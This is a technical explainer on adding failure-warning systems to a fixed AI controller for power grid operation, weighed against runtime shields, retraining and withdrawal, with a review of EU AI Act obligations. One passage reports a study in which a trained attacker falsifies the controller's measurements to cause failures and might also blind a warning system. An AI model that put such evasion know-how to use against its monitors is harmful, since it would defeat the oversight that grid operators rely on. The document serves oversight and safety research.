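# Warning operators when an AI controller's recommendations may fail, without retraining the controller

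## What the warning system does and where it sits in a control room

Companies that run electricity grids are testing AI systems that recommend actions to control room operators, such as switching equipment in a substation to reduce the current through an overloaded line. These recommendations sometimes fail. One response is to add a warning system, a separate program that estimates whether the recommendations will work and warns the operator in advance when they probably will not, without changing the AI. So far, most work on such warning systems has used simulated grids.

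AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, an open-source program of this type, comes with a sample run. An AI manages a simulated grid in five-minute steps, and the warning system has a list of important lines to check. At step 247, it prints an alert that the AI would probably find no workable response if the grid lost one of these lines, 41_48_131. The program gives this alert because the most heavily loaded line in the grid is at 74% of its limit or more and the situation is unfamiliar to the AI. No line has to be overloaded for the alert to appear. The alert appears again at step 251, and the AI fails at step 259, an hour after the first alert. The run is an illustration from the software's documentation, so it doesn't show how often such alerts are right.

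### Overloads, contingencies and the operator's work

A transmission system operator is a company that runs a high-voltage grid, such as TenneT in the Netherlands or RTE in France. Here, "operator" alone means a person in the company's control room. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes the job based on two half-shifts in one of TenneT's control rooms. Operators monitor the grid, calculate what might happen next, telephone power producers and substation staff, and switch equipment. Regular operators mostly coordinate maintenance, and a senior operator takes over when congestion gets complicated.

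Congestion means that the power flowing through a line or transformer is near or above the equipment's limit. For a line, this limit is usually thermal, because too much current overheats the conductor. Line loading is the current divided by the thermal limit, so a value above 1 is an overload. The limit is not perfectly sharp, and Koster notes that operators allow slightly more loading on overhead lines than on underground cables because air cools them better.

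The usual remedy is to change the topology, which is how the lines connect. Inside a substation, lines attach to thick metal conductors called busbars, and opening or closing the coupler between two busbars reroutes power. Switching costs very little. If it is not enough, operators turn to redispatch, in which the grid company pays power stations to change their output, and which requires many phone calls. As a last resort, operators can temporarily give up some backup capacity.

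Backup capacity matters because equipment can fail without notice. The unplanned loss of a component is called a contingency, and a grid is N-1 secure if it would stay within its limits after losing any single component. If two parallel lines can carry 100 units each and are carrying 60 each, neither is overloaded. But if one fails, the other has to carry 120 units, a loading of 1.2, so the grid is not N-1 secure. To be secure, the two lines together can carry at most 100 units, half their physical capacity. According to Koster, operators sometimes temporarily exceed this limit, up to about 60% of physical capacity, knowing that the wrong failure would cause an overload.

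Overloads can spread because protection equipment automatically disconnects an overloaded line, which shifts its power to neighbouring lines, and some of those may then overload and disconnect too. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in a simulator, these disconnections can isolate generators and consumers, and the power-flow calculation then no longer converges on a solution. This represents an emergency and possibly a blackout. In the grid studies, "failure" usually refers to this event, but other applications need their own definition.

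### The policy that makes the recommendations

Most of the AI systems in these studies were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the program observes the state of the grid (line loadings, generator output and the current topology), picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the outcome is better. Over many simulated days, training shifts the program towards actions that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the observed state of the grid and returns a recommended action. Fuxjäger and colleagues trained theirs in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator that RTE develops. They based the reward on the total overload across all lines, which the policy learned to keep small.

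A policy is useful because it can choose quickly from a huge number of options. The test grid that Fuxjäger and colleagues used has 118 substations and 186 lines. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the theoretical upper limit on its topologies at 2^532, too many for any computer to go through. On this grid, combining a switching policy with a redispatch optimiser gave a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for redispatch alone, and cut the cost of redispatch by 60%. The combination also won the 2022 round of L2RPN, a competition that RTE runs on simulated grids.

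A survival rate of 82% still leaves many failures, and Fuxjäger and colleagues examined one possible cause, a wrong forecast. They had the policy plan its switching for one set of conditions, then ran the plan without redispatch in others: wind output 10% higher or lower across the grid, or 25% higher in the east and 25% lower in the west, and the reverse. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, causing overloads that could have been disastrous, and a few did so even when the forecast was right. These harmful recommendations may look much like any others on an operator's screen.

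### Where the warning system connects

The data run in a loop, and the warning system hangs off the side of it:

```
grid --> measurements --> policy --> recommendation --> operator --> grid
              |                            |               ^
              +-----> warning system <-----+               |
                            |                              |
                            +---------- warning -----------+
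```

The policy takes measurements of power flows and switch positions from the grid, along with forecasts of demand and generation, and produces a recommendation. The warning system receives the same data and the policy's output. It may also run its own simulations, for instance by removing a line from a copy of the grid and running the policy on it. The operator sees both the recommendation and the warning, then decides what to do. *AlphaZero* (a shortened title) describes a demonstration of the recommendation part of this process. Once the grid leaves its safe state, the policy searches for switching actions that would bring it back, checks how each would affect N-1 security, and presents a set of them for the operator to choose from.

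The warning system can use the policy's inputs and outputs, but nobody reads or changes the policy's internals. The system can therefore learn when the policy tends to fail, but not why. Its information is limited in other ways. A faulty measurement misleads both the policy and the warning system. The next hour is available only as a forecast, and every error in the grid model carries over into the simulation. The operator may know things that no data feed contains, such as what a power producer has just said on the telephone. The AINETUS program checks only the lines on its list, so operators can infer nothing from the absence of an alert about any other line.

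This arrangement can also be used outside electricity. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) put a statistical wrapper around pre-trained policies in general. The user chooses a lead time, the time between a warning and the failure it predicts, and a limit on the rate of failures that come without a warning. Katz and colleagues prove that the rate stays below the limit.

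### Two kinds of warning

A *recommendation warning* means that the action the policy has proposed for the current state of the grid is unreliable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proposal of this kind for power grids, in which the AI assistant raises an alarm ahead of time when confidence in its actions is low, so that the operator is involved before it is too late.

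A *contingency warning* means that the policy would fail if the grid lost a particular line. The line is still in service and may never be lost, and the policy's current recommendation may be sound. The alert at step 247 in the AINETUS run was a contingency warning.

In practice, the two warnings appear at different times. Fuxjäger and colleagues' policy makes no recommendations while the grid is free of congestion, which is most of the time, so no recommendation warning can appear then. A contingency warning can still appear during these periods, while operators have time to telephone a power station.

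The two kinds of warning also need different tests. If the operator follows a doubtful recommendation, the next few minutes or hours will show whether the doubt was justified. A contingency warning can rarely be checked this way, because the line it concerns usually stays in service. If a false alarm is defined in the ordinary way, as a warning that no failure follows, nearly every contingency warning counts as false, including the correct ones. These warnings can instead be tested by disconnecting the line in simulation. The AINETUS program does this in its live test and prints an alert only if the simulated grid then fails.

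Even so, the two kinds are easy to confuse. The sample run is labeled "normal", meaning it omits the artificial line attacks that the program can add. Yet its closing table counts the alerts about line 41_48_131 as warnings of the failure at step 259, although nothing indicates that the grid ever lost that line. Perhaps the alerts detected a general weakness in the grid. That would be useful to know, but it differs from the prediction the operator would have read.

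### AI in real control rooms

Policies trained by reinforcement learning have not got very far into control rooms. The best-documented AI tool in one is TenneT's GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission system operator has deployed there. It is not a trained policy. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a method that relies on calculation and optimisation, for a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations:

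1. Using forecasts for the next day, the tool calculates the power flows for every topology in scope, both with all components working and with single components out of service. At most three busbar couplers may be open at once.
2. It keeps topologies that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It strings these together into strategies, each of which fixes the topology for every time step of the day. It repeats this with many different weightings of the objectives, such as low line loading and few switching operations.
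4. It picks some 20 to 30 strategies that differ from one another, and the simulator that TenneT already uses in its operations checks each of them in a more exact calculation.

The operator compares the strategies in a table and chooses one. In the first version that TenneT deployed, engineers moved most of this work offline because the full calculation took too long and operators could not have absorbed a new set of strategies every day. Operators instead get a fixed shortlist, which the developers revise perhaps once a month after going through the new strategies with them. Only the final check and the display run daily. Fairly simple switching often lowers the loading of congested lines by 10-20%.

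GridOptions probably needs a separate warning system less than a trained policy would. It has few strategies, operators have had a chance to study them, and the tool recalculates their effects for each new day. The remaining risk is a wrong forecast, and Koster saw operators struggle when forecasts did not match real-time conditions.

Operators seem to like the tool. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. None failed a task, though some asked for help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI support was lower, at 69. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, the tool never gave poor advice in the sessions, so the results cannot show whether operators would notice bad advice without a warning.

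*Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, covers the wider field of software that searches for better topologies. NESO found such software at least partly in operation at 13 transmission companies, but still only in test environments or as limited support for the control room. Only a handful of companies had started to introduce machine learning.

AI already acts without an operator's approval in a related task. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses an AI tool that calculates how much control energy (the reserve power that balances supply and demand) the grid needs and activates it automatically (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators oversee the process but have no recommendation to accept or refuse, so a warning would have to prompt them to step in.

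### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

The failure predictor in the opening example comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for operating critical networks in electricity, railways and air traffic. Bessa, who coordinates the project from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, writes in *AINETUS* that it runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of just under €4 million. IRT SystemX, a participating French research institute, lists the industrial partners as RTE and TenneT for the grid, the Swiss and German railways (SBB and DB Netz), and the air navigation company NAV Portugal.

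The project uses Grid2Op to simulate electricity grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official account of the project's work up to September 2025. The decisions in these sectors are similar. Railway staff reroute and reschedule trains after a disruption, and air traffic staff divide up the airspace so that no controller has too much to handle. But a late train is a different kind of failure from a blackout, so warning systems for railways and air traffic would each need their own definition of failure.

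AINETUS is the open-source platform from the project's work on electricity. It combines policies trained by reinforcement learning with an operator interface and a set of alarm functions, including the failure predictor. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes two grid use cases behind it: congestion management and the move from simulation to real operation. In the second, the assistant has to alert the operator when limitations in the data rule out full autonomy. Such an alert would be close to a recommendation warning, because it concerns doubt about what the AI can do now.

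The platform is still at an early stage in late 2026. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts it, puts it in the "sandbox" stage on its project page, *AINETUS*, and lists smart alarm management among the uses planned for later. Under Bessa's schedule, the partners were to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with software releases planned for March and September 2026 and March 2027. The programme of LF Energy's summit in Berlin listed a talk by Sampaio (2026) for 15 September, which was to present AINETUS as a set of components that grid companies can use together or separately. INESC TEC names the Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, as a user of another of its tools, but still describes industry adoption of AINETUS as an aim.

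## Deciding whether to leave the policy unchanged

A grid company whose policy sometimes fails can add a warning system and leave the policy as it is, retrain the policy, install a runtime shield (a program that automatically blocks unsafe actions), or stop using the policy.

| Response | What it needs | What it fixes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning system | Examples of the policy failing, and an operator with the time and means to do something else | Nothing in the policy, but the operator gets notice | Operators' attention if there are many false alarms, and their caution if they take silence as reassurance |
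| Retrain the policy | Access to the training software, data on the conditions that cause trouble, and a new round of tests | Weaknesses that the new training covers | Behaviour that used to work, and any warning system fitted to the old version |
| Install a shield | A simulator that can check every action in time, and a safe fallback | Actions whose harm appears in the check | Good actions that the shield blocks by mistake |
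| Withdraw the policy | Staff and tools that can do the job without it | All bad recommendations | Whatever the policy was doing well |

A policy that fails fairly often may still be worth keeping. Fuxjäger and colleagues' switching policy sometimes made congestion worse, but the simulated grid survived more often with it than without it, so withdrawing it would have caused more blackouts. In a real control room, the fair comparison is with what operators achieve without the policy, which is much harder to measure.

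### Blocking actions with a runtime shield

A shield checks each action before it reaches the grid. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, does this by simulating one step ahead in Grid2Op. If *s* is the current state of the grid, *a* the proposed action and *f* the simulator, the shield lets the action through only if

```
max over all lines l of  loading_l( f(s, a) )  <=  0.98
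```

Otherwise the shield vetoes the action and the controller does nothing in that step. This is the version in Malik's appendix. In the main text, the limit is 1.0 and the shield searches for the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. The policy can only do nothing or disconnect a single line, so it has far fewer options than a real operator.

Malik tested the shield on a small grid with 14 substations, forcing a line out of service in each run. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

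| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The two-level ("hierarchical") policy has an upper level that chooses a general goal for the topology and a lower level that carries it out. It did best, but a company would have to train it from scratch. A company that wants to keep its existing policy can instead add a shield, which increased survival from 50 steps to 158.

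That is a large gain, but the shield did not keep the grid within its limits. Peak loading still averaged 1.14, which is an overload, even though the shield is meant to block actions that would cause one. The forced outage had probably already overloaded a line in many runs. A veto can stop the policy from making an overload worse, but doing nothing doesn't relieve it. The shield also vetoed about one step in seven, so an operator behind it would often get no recommendation when the grid was in trouble.

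On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield. The ordinary policy's peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the version with only a shield. These results don't support Malik's conclusion that ordinary policies are not good enough for safety-critical grid control. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing two figures, so its numbers may not have been checked carefully.

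Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that build up slowly. In the AINETUS run described earlier, the first alert came twelve steps before the failure, when a one-step shield might have found nothing wrong. A warning system could still use the number of recent shield vetoes as one of its inputs, because Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign that the policy is poorly matched to its limits.

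### Retraining and the Sim2Real test

Of the four responses, only retraining can remove a weakness from the policy itself. Sim2Real, part of the 2023 round of L2RPN, tested how well this works. Contestants trained their agents on a simple grid simulator. The organisers then tested the agents on a more realistic simulator that the contestants hadn't seen, and let them retrain on a few of its scenarios.

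Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company's agent, which had won the main competition, scored 66.24 on the original simulator and 61.74 on the new one without retraining, a loss of about 7%. Retraining raised the score to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss.

This result is weak evidence about other policies, because it covers one agent, one change of simulator and one round of retraining, and Artelys, the company that built the agent, reported the scores. Artelys gives no spread over repeated runs, so some of the 1.55-point gain may be luck. The score, which excludes the competition's separate mark for warnings, combines the costs of energy losses, corrective measures and blackouts with the amount of renewable power that the agent cut. A higher score could therefore mean fewer blackouts, or just lower operating costs on days when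 no blackout was likely.

The agent may also have handled the new simulator better than most agents would, because only part of it is a trained policy. Another part calculates redispatch each time by solving an optimisation problem, and the agent simulates its actions before taking them. A policy that relied entirely on training might have lost more performance on the new simulator and also gained more from retraining.

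### Reasons to leave the policy alone

The most obvious reason to leave the policy unchanged is that earlier test results still apply in similar conditions, since the policy normally gives the same recommendation for the same input. In other conditions, an unchanged policy can do worse than it did in testing, as Artelys' agent did when it lost 7% of its score. Real grids change too, as companies add lines and connect wind farms, so test results go out of date even if nobody changes the policy.

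Leaving the policy unchanged also keeps operators' experience relevant. Someone who has worked with a policy for a year may know that it handles the evening peak well and struggles during maintenance. Retraining could change both. TenneT seems to value familiarity, since its developers go through new GridOptions strategies with the operators before adding them to the shortlist. But experience only helps if it includes failures. If a policy fails badly twice a year, most operators on a rotating shift will never have been at the desk when it happened and will have learned only that the policy works.

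A third reason is that retraining can introduce new failures, and average scores can hide them. Suppose a policy fails in 18 out of 100 test scenarios, and the retrained version fails in 14. If the old version survived 5 of those 14, retraining has fixed 9 failures and added 5 that are new to both the operators and the warning system. Artelys' three scores can't show whether this happened to its agent. A company can find out by running both versions on the same scenarios and comparing the results one by one, so the risk of new failures is at least as much a reason to test carefully as a reason not to retrain.

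The reason I would expect to matter most in practice is commercial. *Many policies will come from suppliers who don't share the training software or the policy's internals.*

A warning system can cover a supplier's controller because it needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, whereas retraining would require the supplier's cooperation. Some warning methods, however, run the policy on thousands of simulated situations, which a licence or a slow interface may rule out. A supplier may also quietly update the controller, in which case the policy is no longer fixed.

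Finally, a company can change and audit the warning system separately from the policy. Engineers can adjust the alarm threshold without changing the recommendations, and an auditor can compare past warnings with what happened without needing to understand the policy. But each new version of the policy will fail in different situations, so the company has to test the warning system again for each one.

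### Reasons against leaving it alone

The weakness remains, and it can be worse than ordinary testing suggests. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, took one trained policy and falsified the measurements it received, without altering the simulated grid itself. They ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of grid time, and disturbed the measurements in three ways:

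- **Random faults.** Measurements went missing or became inaccurate, for half an hour on average. With a 20% chance of a new fault at each step, the policy kept the grid running for about 95% of its usual time.
- **Small deliberate errors.** A program altered measurements by up to 10% at every step to make the policy's best action look less attractive. Survival stayed above 90% of normal.
- **A trained attacker.** A second program learned by reinforcement learning when and how to interfere. Survival fell below 30% of normal.

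The trained attacker changed the policy's choice in only about 53 steps out of 1,000. Random faults, which had an 80% chance of occurring at each step, changed it in about 27 steps but did little damage. The attacker's timing and choice of target seem to have mattered more than the number of changed actions. If the policy never changes, an attacker has plenty of time to learn when and what to attack. The attack requires control over the policy's input data, and retraining might not remove the weakness. But a warning system that receives the same false measurements might also miss the attack.

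Another objection is that warnings burden the operator. They tend to arrive when the grid is already under stress, and the operator must then solve a problem that the policy probably can't. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that every monitoring signal should come with an action chosen in advance and a named person to escalate to. They also prefer designing for worst cases from the start to filtering bad outputs afterwards. Their paper is conceptual and mainly about generative AI, and a company using a supplier's closed policy can't redesign that policy. Still, without a planned response, a warning mostly passes the problem to the operator.

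Engineers also need to validate the warning system by measuring how many failures it misses and how many false alarms it raises. This requires examples of failure, and a policy that rarely fails provides few. Simulation can supply more, but these depend on the simulator. The Sim2Real test gives some idea of how much changing the simulator can affect the results.

Some failures happen too fast for an operator to act on a warning. Protection equipment disconnects overloaded lines automatically, and an operator who needs ten minutes to telephone a power station can't use a two-minute warning. A contingency warning partly avoids this problem because it can appear before the line is lost. A shield is usually more suitable than a warning where software acts without an operator's approval, as Swissgrid's tool for control energy does.

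Together, these arguments support using a fixed policy with a warning system mainly when the company cannot retrain the policy or is still testing a retrained version. They give much less support to leaving a known, fixable weakness in place for years.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which in electricity supply are AI systems intended as safety components. The European Commission's reason is that their failure could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to clarify that a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI that only assists users or optimises performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count.

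It is unclear whether a grid policy counts as a safety component. It looks like performance optimisation if its purpose is to make redispatch cheaper, but like a safety component if operators rely on it to prevent blackouts. Classification is harder still because a bad recommendation does no harm until someone follows it. Tjhay and colleagues treat AI-assisted congestion management as a high-risk task. By contrast, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the route to high-risk classification for infrastructure as narrow, since a system must meet several conditions together. That reading relies on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a non-binding consultation draft.

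The warning system may be easier to classify than the policy. If its stated purpose is to prevent blackouts, it could be a high-risk system even when the policy it monitors is not. A simple rule written by engineers, such as an alert whenever a line reaches 90% of its limit, may not count as AI under the Act.

The high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 for electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

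Systems already in service before December 2027 come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies a legal reason to leave an older policy alone, which is bad for safety. Retraining the policy to fix a weakness may bring new obligations that a company might avoid by ignoring the weakness. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, so state-owned grid companies would need to check whether this includes them.

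Article 14, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A warning system could help with most of this, but it would not be enough alone, because operators also need time and an alternative to override the system.

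Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the requirements). The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that a company that modifies a high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations. Retraining does not automatically count as a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment.

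Whether adding a warning system is itself a substantial modification probably depends on how the company connects and uses it:

- If it reads a copy of the data and shows its warnings on a separate screen, the policy and its purpose stay the same. This is probably not a substantial modification.
- If it hides or reorders recommendations, it changes what operators see and how they oversee the policy. This could affect compliance with Article 14.
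- If the company uses it to justify letting the policy act alone until a warning appears, the intended purpose has changed. This probably is a substantial modification.

It is also unclear whether the policy and the warning system count as one system or two. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the draft guidelines address modular systems whose components jointly influence a decision. A policy and a warning system that both shape the operator's choice could fit that description. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines specifically on substantial modification in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

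The amended Act could also help companies that are developing a warning system get the information they need from suppliers. When a company becomes the new provider of a modified high-risk system, the original provider must generally tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. But a company gets this right only if it also takes on the provider's obligations, so one that leaves the policy unchanged would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract.

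### Guidance on industrial systems and change control

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises infrastructure companies to understand the risks of AI before adopting it, keep people in oversight roles, and plan for safe operation when the AI fails. A warning system fits this advice if operators can continue without the policy.

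In North America, the reliability standard CIP-010 requires companies to keep a record of the software installed on important grid control computers, authorise changes to it and check afterwards that security controls still work. Installing a warning system on one of these computers would require the same process as installing a new version of the policy, so leaving the policy unchanged doesn't avoid change control. Because CIP-010 is about cybersecurity, passing its checks is no evidence that the recommendations or the warnings are reliable.

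### A decision procedure

1. Define failure, then compare how often it happens with the policy and without it. If the policy brings no clear benefit, withdraw it.
2. Compare the likely lead time with the time operators need to respond. If operators would have too little time, use a shield or restrict the policy to situations where they have more.
3. Replay known failures through a short simulation. If it catches the harmful actions and a safe fallback exists, install a shield.
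4. If retraining is possible, retrain a copy and compare it with the current version scenario by scenario. Replace the current version only if the new failures are acceptable.
5. If failures remain that operators could prevent with notice, add a warning system. Decide in advance what each warning should lead to and who is responsible.
6. Before making any of these changes, check with the supplier and a lawyer whether it alters the policy's intended purpose or requires a new assessment.
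7. Set a date to repeat the procedure, and bring it forward if the policy shows signs in service that retraining is due.

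## Predicting failure from the state of the grid and from simulation

A company adding a warning system has to decide which event the system should predict. That choice determines what data the company needs, how early the system can warn operators and what they should conclude from a warning.

### What counts as a failure

In the L2RPN competitions, a run fails when the simulated grid can no longer supply all demand, for example because a cascade has cut off the consumers at one substation. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, call this condition "Game Over". The condition is easy for a program to detect, but it doesn't cover some problems that operators care about. For example, a run still counts as a success if protection equipment disconnects three lines and every consumer keeps power.

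A company could predict a milder event instead, such as any automatic disconnection. Milder events happen more often, so there are more examples to learn from, and they usually come earlier, so the operator has more time before a blackout. But many of these events would have passed without harm.

The definition also needs either a time limit or a named contingency:

```
Failure within a fixed time H:
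    label(t) = 1 if the grid fails between t and t + H
               while the policy keeps running

Failure after the loss of line l:
    label(t, l) = 1 if the grid fails after line l is removed
                  and the policy keeps running
```

A fixed-time label covers failures from any cause, so it depends on how often lines go out of service in the simulator. In Marot and colleagues' simulator, a program called the opponent disconnects a line about once a day. If a real grid loses lines less often, a predictor trained in this simulator will overestimate the risk. A contingency label avoids this problem because it is conditional on losing a particular line. But it requires a separate prediction for every line and doesn't cover failures that start in some other way, such as with a wrong wind forecast.

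An alarm's usefulness also depends on how early it comes. Marot and colleagues count an alarm as valid if it comes 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, and treat 35 minutes as ideal. Less than 10 minutes leaves the operator no time to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead is too vague. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested different limits on how far ahead a monitor predicts failures in software agents built on language models. Longer limits gave earlier warnings, but with no limit the monitor predicted only that a run would fail eventually, which is much less useful than knowing that failure is near.

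### Turning simulated weeks into labelled examples

Because the policy is fixed, engineers can collect its failures by running it in a simulator as often as they like:

1. Run the policy through a simulated week and save the state of the grid at every step, until the week ends or the grid fails.
2. Repeat this with other weeks and other random seeds, which change when and where lines go out of service.
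3. Work backwards from each failure. With a limit of 30 minutes and five-minute steps, the six states before the failure get the label "failure" and earlier states get "survival".
4. Put each week entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Two states five minutes apart are nearly identical, so splitting a week between the two would make the test far too easy.

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) followed a similar procedure on the 118-substation grid. They ran each of three policies ten times on each of 1,662 simulated weeks. The policy that never acts failed in 99% of its runs, and the two that switch substations failed in 70% and 69%.

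These failure rates are high partly because the simulated weeks are hard, with an assumed 2050 generation mix of only 3% fossil fuels and an opponent that disconnects lines. A policy good enough for a control room might fail in only 1% of its runs. The same number of runs would then yield about 166 failures, which may be too few to train a classifier with thousands of inputs.

Contingency labels are easier to collect from a good policy, because engineers can remove a line from any saved state and see what happens instead of waiting for a line to go out of service. The AINETUS program forecasts demand and generation an hour ahead, calculates the power flows, disconnects one of its listed lines in the forecast grid and records whether the grid stays stable. A classifier then learns to predict the result.

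The label's meaning depends on whether the policy keeps running after the disconnection. If it does, the label shows whether the policy can cope with the loss. If nothing acts on the grid, the label shows only whether the grid would survive unaided, so it can record a failure that the policy would have prevented. Both kinds of label also assume that the operator follows every recommendation, which real operators may not do.

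Running these simulations live instead of using a classifier would take a lot of computing. On a grid with 186 lines, running the policy for one hour after each possible line loss takes 2,232 policy steps. Repeating this for 100 versions of the forecast takes over 220,000 steps, and the results are out of date five minutes later. A trained classifier produces a prediction almost at once. The AINETUS live test combines the two methods, using a quick rule to decide when to simulate.

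### Fixed rules

The simplest predictor is a rule that engineers write by hand. Marot and colleagues tested two such rules on a 36-substation grid that the AINETUS program also uses. Their basic rule sends an alarm when one line is out of service while another is overloaded.

The extended rule also simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack, and sends an alarm if the highest predicted loading exceeds a threshold and no alarm has gone out recently. The opponent attacks only ten lines and the rule is given the list, which is some help that it would not have in a real control room.

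Marot and colleagues combined each rule with two policies, one that never acts and an "expert" that simulates many possible actions before choosing one. Neither policy completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so every scenario contained a failure for the rules to predict.

| Policy | Valid alarms, basic rule | Valid alarms, extended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Expert | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

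Simulating line losses clearly helped with the do-nothing policy, where the share of failures with a valid alarm rose from 58% to 88%. With the expert policy, the share rose from 42% to 54%, a difference of three scenarios, which could be due to chance.

The counts also reflect a limit on the number of alarms. Each alarm used one unit of a budget that held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so a rule that used up its budget too early could not send an alarm when the real failure approached. Marot and colleagues don't report how many false alarms each rule sent.

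### Why a better policy is harder to warn about

With the do-nothing policy, an overload during an outage nearly always leads to failure because nothing relieves it. The expert policy often relieves the overload, which makes the alarm false and uses up budget. Some of the failures that the expert could not prevent have causes too complicated for a simple rule to capture. Others follow so soon after a line loss that no alarm based on the current state could come ten minutes before the failure.

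*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a trained policy from an earlier competition. The policy survived the loss of a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in combinations too complex for a human operator to study. It later failed after another line loss that a person could probably have handled. The basic rule would probably have sent alarms during the four hours that the policy managed well, but there may have been little to warn about just before the later line loss.

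One approach is to base the alarm rule on what the policy can fix. The winner of Marot and colleagues' competition searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. It completed 16 of 24 scenarios and sent valid alarms 20 to 45 minutes before five of its eight failures. This was partly luck, because the winner sometimes ran out of alarm budget at the right moment and would otherwise have sent a later alarm.

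The winner's alarm was part of the policy, but a separate warning system could also run the policy on a copy of the grid and check whether the overload clears. It could then check whether any of the recommended actions would leave the grid N-1 secure. The policy in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates the loss of single lines for each of its ten best actions. If every action could lead to an overload, it falls back on the one that works best with all lines in service. An operator would probably want to know when this happens.

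The runner-up in the competition added a trained model to its rules to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate at that moment. This improved its alarm scores by a few points in validation tests.

### A classifier trained on past failures

Lehna and colleagues, who ran the 1,662 weeks, relied on training alone. For each of the policies' 39,635 failures, they first compared the grid five minutes beforehand with the grid at the start of the run, using measures such as line loading, demand, generation and the number of substations with changed switching. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into five groups.

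Unlike the do-nothing policy, the other two policies act on the grid. The "senior" policy switches individual substations when the highest line loading reaches 0.95. The "topology" policy does the same, but also starts searching for a better overall topology when the highest line loading reaches 0.85.

| Failure type | All failures | Do-nothing | Senior | Topology | Average highest loading 5 minutes before |
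|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 39% | 10% | 61% | 58% | 1.03 |
| Disconnected lines | 30% | 56% | 12% | 12% | 1.43 |
| Lower demand | 23% | 26% | 19% | 22% | 1.13 |
| Higher flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1.24 |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.25 |

Each group is named for what stands out in it on average, which is not necessarily what caused the failures. For example, the do-nothing policy never switches a substation, yet 10% of its failures were in the "changed topology" group.

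The last column may help explain Marot and colleagues' results. Most failures of the do-nothing policy are in the group with the heaviest overloads, while most failures of the two active policies are in the group with the lightest. In that lightest group, the worst line was on average only 3% over its limit five minutes before the end. A rule that looks for overloads therefore has a much weaker signal to detect with the active policies.

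Lehna and colleagues then trained classifiers to sort grid states into four classes: failure in 5 minutes, in 15 minutes, or in 25 minutes, and survival. Each state had 4,295 variables. The data contained 189,563 states, half labelled survival and the rest divided equally among the three failure classes. The survival examples came from moments with high line loading, so the classifiers could not succeed just by separating heavily loaded periods from lightly loaded ones.
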